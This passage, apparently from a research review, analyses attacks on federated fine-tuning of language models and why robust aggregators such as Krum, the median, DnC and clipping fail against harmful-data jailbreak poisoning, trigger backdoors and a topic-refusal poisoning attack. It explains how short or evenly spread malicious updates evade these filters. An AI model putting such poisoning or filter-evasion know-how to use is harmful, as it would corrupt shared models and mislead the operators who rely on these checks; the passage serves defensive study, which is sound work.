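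The draws don't explain the run with one attacker. A single malicious client can't outnumber two honest ones, so a perfect majority rule would have removed the attack. But Krum and DnC ended 7 points below FedAvg and 31 points below the run without an attack. This is the study's best evidence that the malicious updates were hard to recognise and that the draws weren't the only reason the aggregators failed. However, this is one run, scored only on refusal phrases, and Krum's formal condition didn't hold in it either.

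### Prompts and random seeds

The safety scores move in steps of 1/520, because the released version of AdvBench has 520 prompts. For two models with true safety rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{520}},$$

which is 3.1 points when both rates are near 50%. A difference of up to about 6 points is then within the usual 95% margin. When both rates are near 10%, as they often are on MD-Judge under attack, the margin is about 3.6 points. Both models answer the same prompts, which probably makes the true margin somewhat smaller.

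The main experiments on Llama2-7B include 24 comparisons of an aggregator with FedAvg on the Rule score. Five differences are larger than the margin, and all five are gains (two each for Krum and DnC, and one for the median). If no aggregator had an effect, we would expect about one difference of that size.

The margin covers only the choice of prompts. Training the same system again with another random seed would also change the scores, and neither Ye and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues report repeated runs. The second study lists two separate runs without an attack for each honest dataset, which is the only hint of repetition. On Llama3.1-8B with WildChat, these runs scored 84.8 and 82.3 on Rule.

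Runs under attack probably vary more, because chance decides how often the malicious clients take part. If three of the ten clients are malicious, they fill an average of 90 of the 300 places in a run, with a standard deviation of 7. A lucky run might have 76 (about 25%) and an unlucky one 104 (about 35%). This matters when comparing aggregators if they didn't all face the same draws of clients.

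Some of the results look like noise of this kind. FedAvg on Llama2-7B was slightly safer with three attackers than with two. On Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen, its Rule score rose from 53 to 57 when the number of attackers went from three to four. DnC did 9 points better against two attackers than against one, which is hard to explain.

With three updates from clients of equal size, a trimmed mean that removes one value from each end leaves only the median, and one that removes none is the plain average. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) similarly reports identical results for the trimmed mean and the median with four clients. When two of the four were malicious, both methods failed exactly as badly as plain averaging. The study also found that under attacks meant to ruin accuracy in general, Krum's results varied more from run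 to run than those of the trimmed mean or the median.

In the chat experiments the trimmed mean usually scored close to FedAvg, so it may have removed nothing. On Llama2-7B it was within 4 points of FedAvg on Rule with every pair of datasets, but 8 points below the median with WildChat and MaliciousGen. If it did remove nothing, all its differences from FedAvg are noise, including those of 9 points on Rule and 17 on MD-Judge on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen. Trimming can be implemented in other ways, so this isn't proof, but it is a good reason not to rank the aggregators by differences of 5 or 10 points in single runs.

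The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. Krum and DnC each beat FedAvg on Rule in all eight settings that Ye and colleagues tried with 30% malicious clients. If the runs were independent, an aggregator with no effect would do this about once in 256 times. Both therefore probably improve Rule scores slightly, although when the experiment was repeated on Llama3.1-8B, the benefit appeared only with LMSYS-Chat. On Qwen, Multi-Krum, DnC and FLAME gained 12 to 20 points on Rule and 15 to 38 on MD-Judge, improvements too large and consistent to dismiss.

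The remaining damage was also too large to be explained by noise. In every run with 30% malicious clients, on all four models, each standard aggregator scored at least 17 points lower on Rule than the run without an attack. None of them brought safety close to what the honest clients would have reached alone. But in all the runs with ten clients, the server drew only three per round. Neither study tested a server that includes every client in every round, where seven honest clients would always have outnumbered the three attackers.

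## Experiments that vary how alike the honest clients are

In the chat experiments, standard aggregators recovered at most a little over half of the safety that an attack removed. An earlier study by Li and colleagues (2024) obtained both better and worse results by changing only the honest clients' data while keeping the attack and the number of attackers fixed. Two aggregators stopped the attack almost completely when every honest client had medical questions, but failed when half of those clients had mathematics problems instead.

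### Medical questions, mathematics, or both

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, a small chat model, with LoRA for 20 rounds. Twelve honest and three malicious clients took part in every round, and each trained for 50 steps on batches of four examples. The malicious clients trained on harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails. The honest clients held either multiple-choice questions from medical board exams (MedQA) or mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions (MetaMathQA). In the mixed runs, six honest clients held each kind.

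The table shows attack success on AdvBench in percent. Before fine-tuning it was 1.3%.

| Rule | Medical only | Mathematics only | Six clients of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

Attack success on JailbreakBench, a second set of harmful requests, followed the same pattern.

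With medical clients, DnC and ClippedClustering left the model as safe as it had been before training. This is strong evidence that rules first tested on image classifiers can stop the harmful-data attack on a language model. Medical accuracy still rose from 57% to 64% with both rules, about as much as with plain averaging. Mathematics accuracy fell from 80% to 71% with averaging but only to 79% with the two rules, so most of the loss with averaging probably came from the malicious clients rather than the medical training.

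The AdvBench rates after training are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that Li and colleagues used 200 prompts. With 200 prompts, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates near 45% is about 10 points, so the median's gain of 9 points with mathematics clients may be due to chance, but the gap between 50% and 3% is too large to be. However, each figure comes from one model and apparently one run.

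### Why the median fails among similar clients

The median and the geometric median did not protect the medical clients at all. The honest clients were alike and outnumbered the attackers four to one in every round, so neither differences among them nor unlucky draws of clients can explain the failure.

A likely reason is that the attack changes very many weights by a little. Suppose the honest clients' values for one weight are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the malicious fifth of the clients have the same scatter but a mean that is higher by $\Delta$. The average moves by $0.2\Delta$. In a large group of clients, the median moves by the $m$ that solves

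$$0.8\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)+0.2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-\Delta}{\sigma}\right)=0.5.$$

| Malicious shift $\Delta$ | Shift of the average | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | $0.10\sigma$ | $0.10\sigma$ |
| $1\sigma$ | $0.20\sigma$ | $0.18\sigma$ |
| $3\sigma$ | $0.60\sigma$ | $0.32\sigma$ |
| $10\sigma$ | $2.00\sigma$ | $0.32\sigma$ |

The median defends well against a large shift but barely against one smaller than the scatter among honest clients' updates. The geometric median, which favours updates near the centre, has a similar weakness. The adapter in these runs has 29.9 million weights, and if ordinary scatter across them puts every update at about the same distance from the centre, every client gets about the same influence and the result is close to the plain average.

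ClippedClustering depends only on the relative similarity of the updates. Cosine similarity adds up small differences over all the weights, so honest clients can be consistently a little closer to one another than to the attackers even when no single weight looks unusual. That gap is enough for ClippedClustering to separate the twelve honest clients from the three attackers.

### How a second subject defeats clustering

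The mixed runs contain three groups: six medical clients, six mathematics clients and three malicious ones. ClippedClustering divides clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, so two of these groups have to merge. If the honest groups merge, the server keeps all twelve honest clients and discards the three malicious ones. If the malicious clients merge with either honest group, the server keeps those nine clients and discards the other six. This removes half of the honest clients and raises the malicious share from 20% to 33%.

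The defence therefore works only if the two honest subjects resemble each other more than either resembles the harmful data, and there is little reason to expect this. *Which and When to Admit* (2026) reports that multiple-choice answers, free-form text, dialogue and code each push a LoRA adapter in a different direction, and that the cosine similarity between datasets turns negative in a varied collection. A long worked solution may well resemble a harmful answer of several paragraphs more than it resembles a multiple-choice answer.

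The accuracy figures suggest that the server didn't separate the clients this cleanly. If it had kept the mathematics clients and the attackers in every round, the model would have learned no medicine. When all honest clients had mathematics, medical accuracy fell to 53% even though ClippedClustering kept the attack out. In the mixed run, medical accuracy rose to 61%, and mathematics accuracy was 81%. So either the server accepted different clients from round to round, usually including the attackers, or the clustering excluded only a few clients at a time. Li and colleagues don't report which clients the server accepted, so we can't tell which of these happened.

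Other clustering rules have similar trouble. *FedSurrogate* (2026) criticises FLAME for often rejecting honest clients when their data differ.

For DnC, a second subject can be worse than a distraction. Suppose the three groups' updates are equally far apart, at distance $s$ from each other, and clients in the same group send identical updates. The variance along the line between the two honest subjects is

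$$\frac{12}{15}\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)^2 = 0.20\,s^2,$$

while along the line from the honest average to the attackers it is

$$\frac{3}{15}\cdot\frac{12}{15}\cdot\frac{3}{4}s^2 = 0.12\,s^2.$$

DnC would therefore score clients along the line between medicine and mathematics. Every honest client lies $s/2$ from the centre on that line and gets a score of $s^2/4$. The attackers lie at the centre and score zero, so DnC removes only honest clients.

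Real updates won't form a perfect triangle, but the accuracy figures fit this account. In the mixed run, DnC lowered medical accuracy from its starting level to 52%, while the other rules raised it to between 58% and 62%. DnC also had the highest mathematics accuracy of the five rules, so it probably discarded medical clients more often than mathematics ones.

### DnC's failure on mathematics

The clients all trained on mathematics, so a mix of subjects can't explain why attack success reached 86% with DnC, compared with only 50% with plain averaging. Li and colleagues give no reason for it. If DnC had removed clients at random, the malicious share would have stayed at 20% on average, so DnC probably removed honest clients more often than malicious ones. It can't have removed all the honest ones, since mathematics accuracy still rose to 83%.

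By the same calculation as before, attackers whose average update lies at a distance $D$ from the honest average add a variance of $0.16D^2$ along the line between the two averages. DnC examines a different line, and so can fail this way, if the honest updates have a standard deviation above about $0.4D$ along that line. Updates from the mathematics clients may have exceeded this threshold while those from the medical clients stayed below it.

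ClippedClustering did find the attackers among mathematics clients, so the attackers' updates must have differed in direction from the honest ones. DnC may have missed them because of differences in length. It uses updates at their full length, so a few unusually long honest updates could account for most of the variance, whereas ClippedClustering uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by rescaling all updates to the same length before running DnC.

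Whatever the cause, DnC's 1% on medical questions is a poor reason to trust it. A server operator who tested it only on that task would have expected good protection, but on mathematics it gave a worse result than no defence.

### Backdoors among similar clients

The closest later tests use other attacks and mostly keep honest clients alike. *FedLNS* (2026) trains a GPT model on Wikipedia text while malicious clients corrupt the training targets. As the share of malicious clients rose from zero to 40%, perplexity rose by 28% with FedAvg, 18% with the median, 17% with Multi-Krum and 15% with FLAME. It rose more than with FedAvg when the aggregator was the trimmed mean (36%) or norm clipping (48%). Having similar clients was evidently not enough for good protection. However, the models were weak, and even the method that *FedLNS* proposes had a perplexity of about 1,250 with no attackers.

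Backdoor tests gave a much clearer result. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) divided question-answering data evenly among ten clients and fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B for 100 rounds. All the clients were honest, but some had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, which made up 10% of their data. The trigger was either a nonsense string such as "cf" or the ordinary word "Firstly". In the paper's example, it made the model add an invitation to click a malicious link.

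Without a defence, attack success rose from under 1% with one affected client to over 60% with four. Krum and FreqFed kept it close to zero when fewer than half of the clients were affected, but failed when more than half were. FreqFed converts updates into frequencies and clusters the result. Both defences lowered accuracy by one or two points. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before taking a robust average such as the median, did poorly whether fewer or more than half of the clients were affected.

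The way Krum scores updates explains the sharp change. With ten clients and $f=3$, each update's score is the sum of its distances to the five nearest updates. If four clients are affected, each has only three others like it, so its score includes at least two long distances to clean clients. A clean client has five clean neighbours, so its score need not include any long distances. With six affected clients, each affected client has five others like it and each clean client has only three, so Krum reliably picks a poisoned update. Krum did well here even with four affected clients, one more than its proof allows for.

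This is the strongest result so far for Krum on a large language model, but the conditions favored Krum. The honest clients had similar data, the poison taught one fixed response, and all affected clients learned the same thing. The harmful-data attack, by contrast, teaches thousands of different answers.

### When every honest client has some poison

The aggregators need a majority of updates to be clean. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, an honest majority, meaning a majority of people or organisations with good intentions, did not ensure this. Anyone can post poisoned conversations on a public site or submit them to a crowdsourcing project, and many honest clients may then train on them.

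Zhao and colleagues model the update of an affected client as

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{backdoor}} + \epsilon_k,$$

where $\lambda$ is the contribution of the poisoned examples and $\epsilon_k$ is noise. The clients' noise partly cancels when the server averages their updates. The backdoor parts all point the same way, so they add up.

If every client has the same amount of poison and the backdoor adds the same vector $v$ to every update, the distances between updates don't change. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median then each return what they would have returned without the poison, plus all of $v$. Improving how these rules compare clients cannot remove $v$.

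How the poison is distributed across clients matters more than its total amount. Poison makes up a tenth of the data whether one client in ten has only poisoned data or all ten have 10% poisoned data. A rule that rejects one client can remove all the poison in the first case but at most a tenth of it in the second. When the poison was spread evenly, poisoning 2% of each client's data gave an attack success rate above 70%, and poisoning 6% gave about 95%.

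*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested this case on 25 similar clients, all with 10% poison, and combined four datasets with four kinds of trigger. Krum and the median each left attack success above 90% in 12 of the 16 combinations. One exception paired a biblical writing style as the trigger with Natural Questions, a set of questions with supporting passages. Attack success there fell from 99% without a defence to between 8% and 20% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FreqFed. That trigger may have affected the clients' updates unevenly, but the results don't show why attack success fell.

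*ProtegoFed* also describes a remedy that does not change the aggregation rule. Clients compare the gradients of their own examples and delete the suspicious ones before training. In tests with malicious clients that skipped this step, cleaning alone still allowed an attack success rate of 40% when four clients in ten were malicious. Adding FreqFed, which worked once the honest clients' data was clean, reduced the rate to zero.

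The same problem could arise with harmful instructions, because collections of real chats include some answers that a model should not have given. If most honest clients train on a few of these answers, a robust aggregator will preserve what their updates have in common, just as it preserves the backdoor.

### Which differences could explain the conflict with the chat results

| | Li and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Chat experiments |
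|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Harmful data | Backdoor in 10% of an affected client's data | Harmful data |
| Honest data | One or two narrow tasks | One question-answering dataset | Open-ended chat |
| Clients per round | 15 of 15 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Best standard result | Full protection with one task, none with two | Full protection with a clean majority | About half of the lost safety recovered |

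The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different rules. Li and colleagues didn't test Krum, and neither Ye and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues tested ClippedClustering. The median failed in both kinds of experiment. DnC is the only rule that did very well in one kind and poorly in the other, and it also failed in two of the three settings Li and colleagues tried.

Participation may explain the difference. The three attackers never had a majority among Li and colleagues' 15 clients, whereas attackers sometimes did in the chat experiments. Dao and colleagues also found that realistic participation exposes failures in backdoor defences that had looked sound. Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a few rounds of attack can do lasting damage. Three malicious clients joined nine honest medical clients for only the first five rounds, with no robust aggregator,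 and attack success on AdvBench reached as much as 57%. After the attackers left, several more rounds of medical training barely changed the rate, presumably because medical questions don't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Chat clients with some refusals in their data might repair more of the damage.

But participation can't be the whole explanation. Every rule failed in the mixed runs with all clients participating, and in the chat experiments Krum and DnC failed even against a single attacker.

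The starting model may also matter. A safety-trained model such as Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct assigns low probability to harmful answers, so training on them produces large, consistent gradients at first. Training on exam questions doesn't push the model in the same direction. Ye and colleagues used a plain pre-trained model, which honest and malicious clients both had to teach to answer questions at all. That would make honest and malicious updates more alike. Starting from a safety-trained model isn't enough to make a defence work, though. The mixed runs used one, and so did the *FedGraph* tests in which FLAME gave Llama-2-7B-Chat essentially no protection.

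The narrow tasks seem to best explain the successes. A client with only medical exam questions trains on one repeated format, so twelve such clients should send very similar updates. A client with 500 chats may train on poems, code and travel advice, and the 160 examples it uses in a round differ from those of the next client. This explanation agrees with the theory, in which the possible error grows with the differences among honest updates, and with the results for Dim-Krum, which failed much more often when clients differed more.

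Li and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.001, fifty times that of Zhao, Hu and Liu. At that rate, 50 steps let each client move far towards its own task in a single round. This could make attackers easier to recognise among similar clients and make honest clients with different tasks look further apart.

The existing runs cannot separate these causes because several conditions change at once. A useful experiment would repeat the chat runs with all ten clients in every round and include ClippedClustering. If attack success stayed high, the variety of the chats would be the likely reason.

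### How diverse real instruction data are

Whether the medical or the mixed runs are the better guide depends on who joins a federation. Twelve hospitals tuning a model for one kind of question may resemble the medical clients, but ordinary chatbot users almost certainly don't.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *FedLLM-Bench*, measured how such users differ. They divided existing collections by the person who had contributed each example, or by internet address where no name was available, instead of dealing examples out at random. Three of the resulting datasets are for instruction tuning:

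| Dataset | Clients | Examples per client (mean ± standard deviation) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Aya | 38 | 671 ± 815 | Instructions in eight languages |
| Fed-ChatbotIT | 237 | 26 ± 33 | Single questions to chatbots |
| Fed-WildChat | 100 | 527 ± 477 | Conversations with ChatGPT |

Clients differed in language, in the length of their requests and in the verbs they used most. In a plot of text embeddings from ten clients per dataset, examples from the same client tended to cluster. Dividing the same data among clients at random would hide these differences, because each client would get a little of everyone's data. Clients also held very unequal amounts of data. Rules such as Krum and the median ignore these amounts, so a client with ten examples can have as much influence as one with hundreds.

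These differences are between texts, but an aggregator receives only updates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) partly show how the two are related in *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning*. They briefly trained four clients, two on classifying the sentiment of film reviews and two on deciding whether a passage answers a question. The $B$ matrices were very similar for clients with the same task and much less similar for clients with different tasks. The $A$ matrices showed no such pattern, so a server that compares whole adapters mixes a useful signal with a less useful one.

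Gradients from honest tasks can even point in opposing directions. *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) trained one adapter on code together with medical and mathematical data, and measured a cosine similarity of −0.42 between the gradient from the code and the gradient from the other data. The latter was also about five times as long. A rule that treats opposing or unusually long gradients as malicious would have flagged an honest client there, though the measurement covers only one part of one layer of a small model.

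Such disagreement can be useful. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, Choi and Kim (2026) looked for the main directions along which the gradients of 136 datasets disagree, a calculation close to DnC's. They split the datasets along those directions, trained a separate model on each part and averaged the models. The averaged model had a mean score of 57.0 on eight benchmarks, against 54.3 for one model trained on everything. Most of the data paired images with text, though the method also worked on text alone. DnC would rank the datasets at the far ends of those directions as the most suspicious, even though combining them helped.

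Clients whose questions look alike may still send quite different updates. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences by the similarity of their meaning and by the similarity of the LoRA gradients they produced in Llama 2-7B, and the two measures correlated poorly. The clusters in *FedLLM-Bench* therefore can't show how far apart those users' updates would be.

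## Measurements of the updates themselves

Researchers can tell whether harmful updates stand out only by measuring the updates themselves. They can compare the updates' directions, using cosine similarity, or their lengths. Few such measurements exist for harmful data, and several come from models that one party trained without a federation.

### A map of ten clients

Ye and colleagues compared the directions of ten clients' updates in the final round, round 100. Six honest clients trained on conversations from LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, or on examples from Dromedary-verbose, another instruction dataset. Four malicious clients trained on BeaverTails or MaliciousGen. Each dataset was used by two clients. The 45 pairwise similarities did not show the four malicious clients as a group that resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Such a group would have appeared if harmful training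 had a direction of its own.

They also plotted the weight that four aggregators gave each client. Krum, DnC, FoolsGold and Residual all left some malicious clients with influence, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero. This version of Krum was probably Multi-Krum, because plain Krum keeps only one client and would have given zero to at least five of the six honest ones. If it dropped four clients, the same as the number of attackers, two of those dropped were malicious, only slightly more than the average of 1.6 from dropping four at random.

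The aggregators apparently received all ten updates here, so an unlucky draw of three clients can't explain the result. But four attackers among ten clients is one more than Krum's proof allows.

The map is weaker evidence than it looks. Ye and colleagues report no distinct clusters of any kind, so apparently even two clients with the same honest dataset didn't stand out as a pair. If the map doesn't show that two clients share a dataset, it could easily fail to show harmful training too.

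Small differences are also hard to see on a coloured map. Two unrelated updates with four million independent entries typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.0005 of zero. If pairs of honest clients had a similarity of 0.32 and mixed pairs had 0.30, the gap would be about 40 times that size, yet the colours would look the same. Whether an aggregator could use such a gap depends on how much the similarities vary among honest clients, just as the error rate for a single weight depends on $\Delta/\sigma$.

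Harmful updates may be easier to recognise in round 5 than in round 100, and a single map can't rule that out. By round 100, the shared model has already learned from both kinds of client, so it gives harmful answers a higher probability than it did at first, and training on them probably changes its weights less. The learning rate has also fallen from its starting value of 0.00005. Tao and colleagues found that LoRA updates drift as the learning rate falls and the shared model changes, and that two of their detectors became steadily less precise in later rounds.

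### What useful and harmful training have in common

Ye and colleagues say the aggregators fail because honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer directly and in detail. The missing cluster is consistent with that explanation, but the map doesn't test it.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, provide a more direct test on five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned each model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers from BeaverTails. From each update they took the main directions, meaning the few that together account for a chosen share of its squared length. With one update's directions as the columns of $Q_U$ and the other's as the columns of $Q_H$, the overlap is

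$$\frac{\lVert Q_U^\top Q_H\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_U,k_H)},$$

where $k_U$ and $k_H$ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 when the two sets are at right angles and 1 when they span the same space.

They also measured how much each update overlapped with the change made by the developers' own alignment training. The strongest overlap was between the harmful and the mathematics updates, although harmful training undoes alignment and so might be expected to overlap most with it.

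This supports Ye and colleagues' explanation, but the overlap ignores signs. An update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1, even though their cosine similarity is −1. Useful and harmful training evidently change the same parts of the model, but may change them in different directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data and tried to remove the harmful part of the update by deleting the directions in which alignment training had changed the model most. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. A server that tried to remove unsafe directions from client updates would probably also lose useful learning.

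A large component shared by two updates can hide a real difference between them. *Safety Offset Learning* also compares the updates from its suspicious-sounding rewordings with those from the original requests. Over all entries of one type of weight matrix, the two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.62. On the 5% of entries where they differed most, it was −0.06. This drop is partly a result of selecting entries where the updates disagree. Similarity to updates from truly harmful training is better evidence. On the selected entries, similarity to the update from one harmful dataset was 0.13 for the suspicious rewordings and 0.04 for the original requests. For another harmful dataset, the values were 0.23 and 0.20. The difference is real but small, and a server would have to find the right entries without a matched harmless update for comparison.

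The entries of LoRA's two matrices aren't even unique. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) points out that for any invertible matrix $R$,

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA.$$

A client could double every entry of $B$ and halve every entry of $A$ without changing the model at all, but the distances between its matrices and everyone else's would change. Clients in a federation start each round from the same $A$ and $B$, which limits the problem without removing it. The paper compares the products instead. This needn't be slow, because

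$$\langle B_iA_i,\,B_jA_j\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\big((B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)\big),$$

and both brackets on the right are small square matrices with as many rows as the adapter's rank. A map of products might look different from a map of adapter entries.

Harmful training also shows more clearly in a model's hidden activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) than in the direction of the weights. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) measured how much these activations changed between successive checkpoints of fine-tuning. They changed 3 to 43 times as much with two harmful datasets as with an ordinary one. A standard aggregator can't detect this difference because it never runs the model.

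### Malicious clients that teach refusal

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested an attack with the opposite aim, in which malicious clients train the model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic, such as the Democratic Party in the United States. To limit the refusals to that topic, the clients also train the model on helpful answers to the same questions about other parties.

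Ten clients trained Llama2-7B, and all of them sent updates in every round. Each honest client had 500 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 3% safety examples mixed in. The two malicious clients only changed their data in the simpler version of the attack. In the stronger version, they also gave extra weight to refusals in the training loss, which goes beyond what a harmful-data attacker may do.

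The table shows the percentage of questions about the chosen topic that the finished model refused. MESAS applies several statistical tests to the updates. AlignIns compares each update's direction with that of the previous round's combined update.

| Defence | Changed data only | Changed data and loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 98 |
| Multi-Krum | 92 | 96 |
| FreqFed | 94 | 97 |
| MESAS | 93 | 96 |
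| AlignIns | 91 | 94 |

The test set had 100 questions, so a four-point difference could be chance, and there is no good evidence that any defence helped. With a defence in place, the model refused 2% to 11% of questions on other topics. It also remained helpful and mostly refused harmful requests, so ordinary quality and safety checks would have missed the attack.

The conditions favoured the defences because honest clients outnumbered attackers four to one in every round and drew on one dataset. Krum and FreqFed had stopped backdoors under similar conditions in experiments by Zhao, Hu and Liu.

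To find out why the defences failed, Al Mamun and colleagues measured the length of each client's update, which is the distance between the client's adapter and the shared model of the previous round. The refusal updates were shorter than the honest ones.

A short update has an advantage under Krum. Suppose every honest update consists of a common part $m$ and an individual part of length $s$, and the individual parts are at right angles to each other and to $m$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then $2s^2$. The squared distance from an honest update to an update of almost zero length is

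$$\lVert m\rVert^2 + s^2.$$

If the part of each honest update that is specific to its client is longer than the part the honest updates share, an update near zero is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to each other. The refusal updates weren't that short, but the same arithmetic reduces their distance to the honest updates.

### The argument from KL divergence

Al Mamun and colleagues also explain the short updates theoretically, using KL divergence, which measures how far a new set of probabilities is from an old one. Making a fairly unlikely response common produces a small divergence, much smaller than making an almost impossible response common. A safety-trained model already refuses some requests, and the first few words determine whether a response is a refusal. The attacker therefore only has to make refusals more frequent on one topic.

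For example, suppose a model refuses 1% of questions on a topic and the attacker wants it to refuse 95%. The smallest possible KL divergence is about 4.2. If the attacker instead wants a kind of answer that the model gives once in a million times, the minimum is about 12.9. Requiring particular wordings raises the minimum further.

Al Mamun and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning Llama2-7B on 100 prompts, paired either with refusals or with answers the model was very unlikely to give. Training on the refusals produced smaller gradients. This supports the idea, but the theorem is about the probabilities of answers and doesn't cover how far the weights must move to change them.

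The argument also gives little reason to expect jailbreak updates to be longer. An attacker who wants compliance usually doesn't care which compliant answer the model gives. If a safety-trained model complies with 1% of harmful requests, raising that to 95% requires a change of 4.2, the same as the refusal attack. A plain pre-trained model, such as the one Ye and colleagues started from, may already comply more often, in which case the required change is smaller.

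### Do the same defences catch jailbreaks?

According to Al Mamun and colleagues, existing defences detect and mitigate older poisoning attacks, including jailbreaks. If those attacks include plain harmful data, this claim contradicts Ye and colleagues.

The evidence for this claim is thin. Al Mamun and colleagues make it in one sentence with three citations, and they give no attack success rates for jailbreaks under the four defences. That sentence describes attacks that use a trigger, so the claim would be about backdoors.

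Their only relevant measurement is the plot of distances, where the jailbreak updates are longer than the refusal updates. But a filter has to distinguish jailbreak updates from honest ones, and the refusal updates are unusually short, so this comparison doesn't show that the jailbreak updates are outliers.

The claim could still be true in their setting. Their honest clients all had Alpaca data and some refusals, so their updates were probably similar to each other and partly opposed to a jailbreak. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, mapped honest clients with three different datasets. Settling this would require running the plain harmful-data attack against the Alpaca clients and reporting the safety scores for each defence.

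### Why a small change can alter refusals

*When Safety Routing Breaks* uses the Fisher information to estimate how much refusals depend on a few sensitive directions in the weights. The Fisher information measures how strongly a small change to the weights in each direction alters the probability of a given answer. The most sensitive direction in each weight matrix accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for answers to science questions. In one of the last layers, the figures were 72% and 22%.

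The paper then fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows attack success in percent.

| Model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| The same, with 256 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

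With 100 examples, LoRA mostly preserved the refusals, though less well in the model with extra safety training. With 5,000 examples, much of that protection was gone in Llama but not in Qwen. Ten clients with 500 examples each also have 5,000 in total, so federated fine-tuning could do similar damage even without an attack.

The damaged model still contained information about which requests were harmful, but its last layers no longer turned that information into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant ones. Starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced attack success, from 60% to 2% in one version of Llama and from 86% to 35% in another.

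Repair also took little data. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. A few honest clients with refusals in their data might therefore undo a good deal of harm, provided the aggregator doesn't reject their updates as outliers.

Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region of weight space for safety. Their finding is compatible with these results, because refusals can depend on a few directions that useful training also relies on. In that case, a server can't protect refusals by blocking all movement along those directions without also hindering useful training.

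The danger may also be hard to detect by checking updates from the first few rounds. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* derives a law under which the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so twice as much training does 16 times the damage. The first updates may avoid the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training loss gradually pushes later ones towards them.

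### What clipping can and can't limit

Norm clipping relies on malicious updates being much longer than honest ones. *MARS* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect this of backdoor attacks: the best weights for the backdoor are far from the best weights for the main task, so the malicious client has to move the weights further.

When a client trains normally, Adam limits how far its weights can move. Each step moves a weight by roughly one learning rate $\eta$, so after $T$ steps it has moved about $T\eta$ if the gradient always had the same sign, but only about $\sqrt{T}\,\eta$ if the signs were random. The chat experiments used ten steps, so even if harmful data pushed every weight consistently and honest data pushed at random, the harmful updates would be only about $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ times as long as the honest ones.

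Clipping would help in that extreme case. If three of ten clients were malicious and sent updates three times the honest length, they would supply 56% of the total length. Clipping every update to the honest length would reduce their share to 30%, which is what they would have under plain averaging if all updates were equally long. But the harmful-data attack works even when each attacker has no more influence than an ordinary client. In the chat experiments, even two attackers in ten did severe damage.

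In the refusal attack, malicious updates are shorter than honest ones, which is the opposite of the assumption behind limiting update length. Suppose two malicious clients send updates of length 0.7 and eight honest clients send updates of length 1. The malicious clients supply 15% of the total length. A limit of 1 changes nothing, and a limit of 0.7 shortens only the honest updates, which raises the malicious share to 20%.

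The limit is hard to choose. If it is the median length, as in *SABRE-FL* (2025), the server shortens about half of the updates in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. A fixed limit has to suit the training method and the number of training steps. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a model trained with LoRA had moved about 1/250 as far after 256 steps as one with all its weights trained. The LoRA distance grew more than 3,000-fold between the first step and the 256th.

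LoRA's protection at 100 examples suggests that limiting how far the weights move can preserve refusals for a while, which is a reason to keep updates short. But clipping shortens the useful and harmful parts of an update in the same proportion. If the server halves every update, the model learns more slowly and may reach much the same point after about twice as many rounds.

An attacker that can write its own updates has even more freedom to avoid detection. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) describes updates designed to imitate honest ones and pass filters based on distance or similarity.

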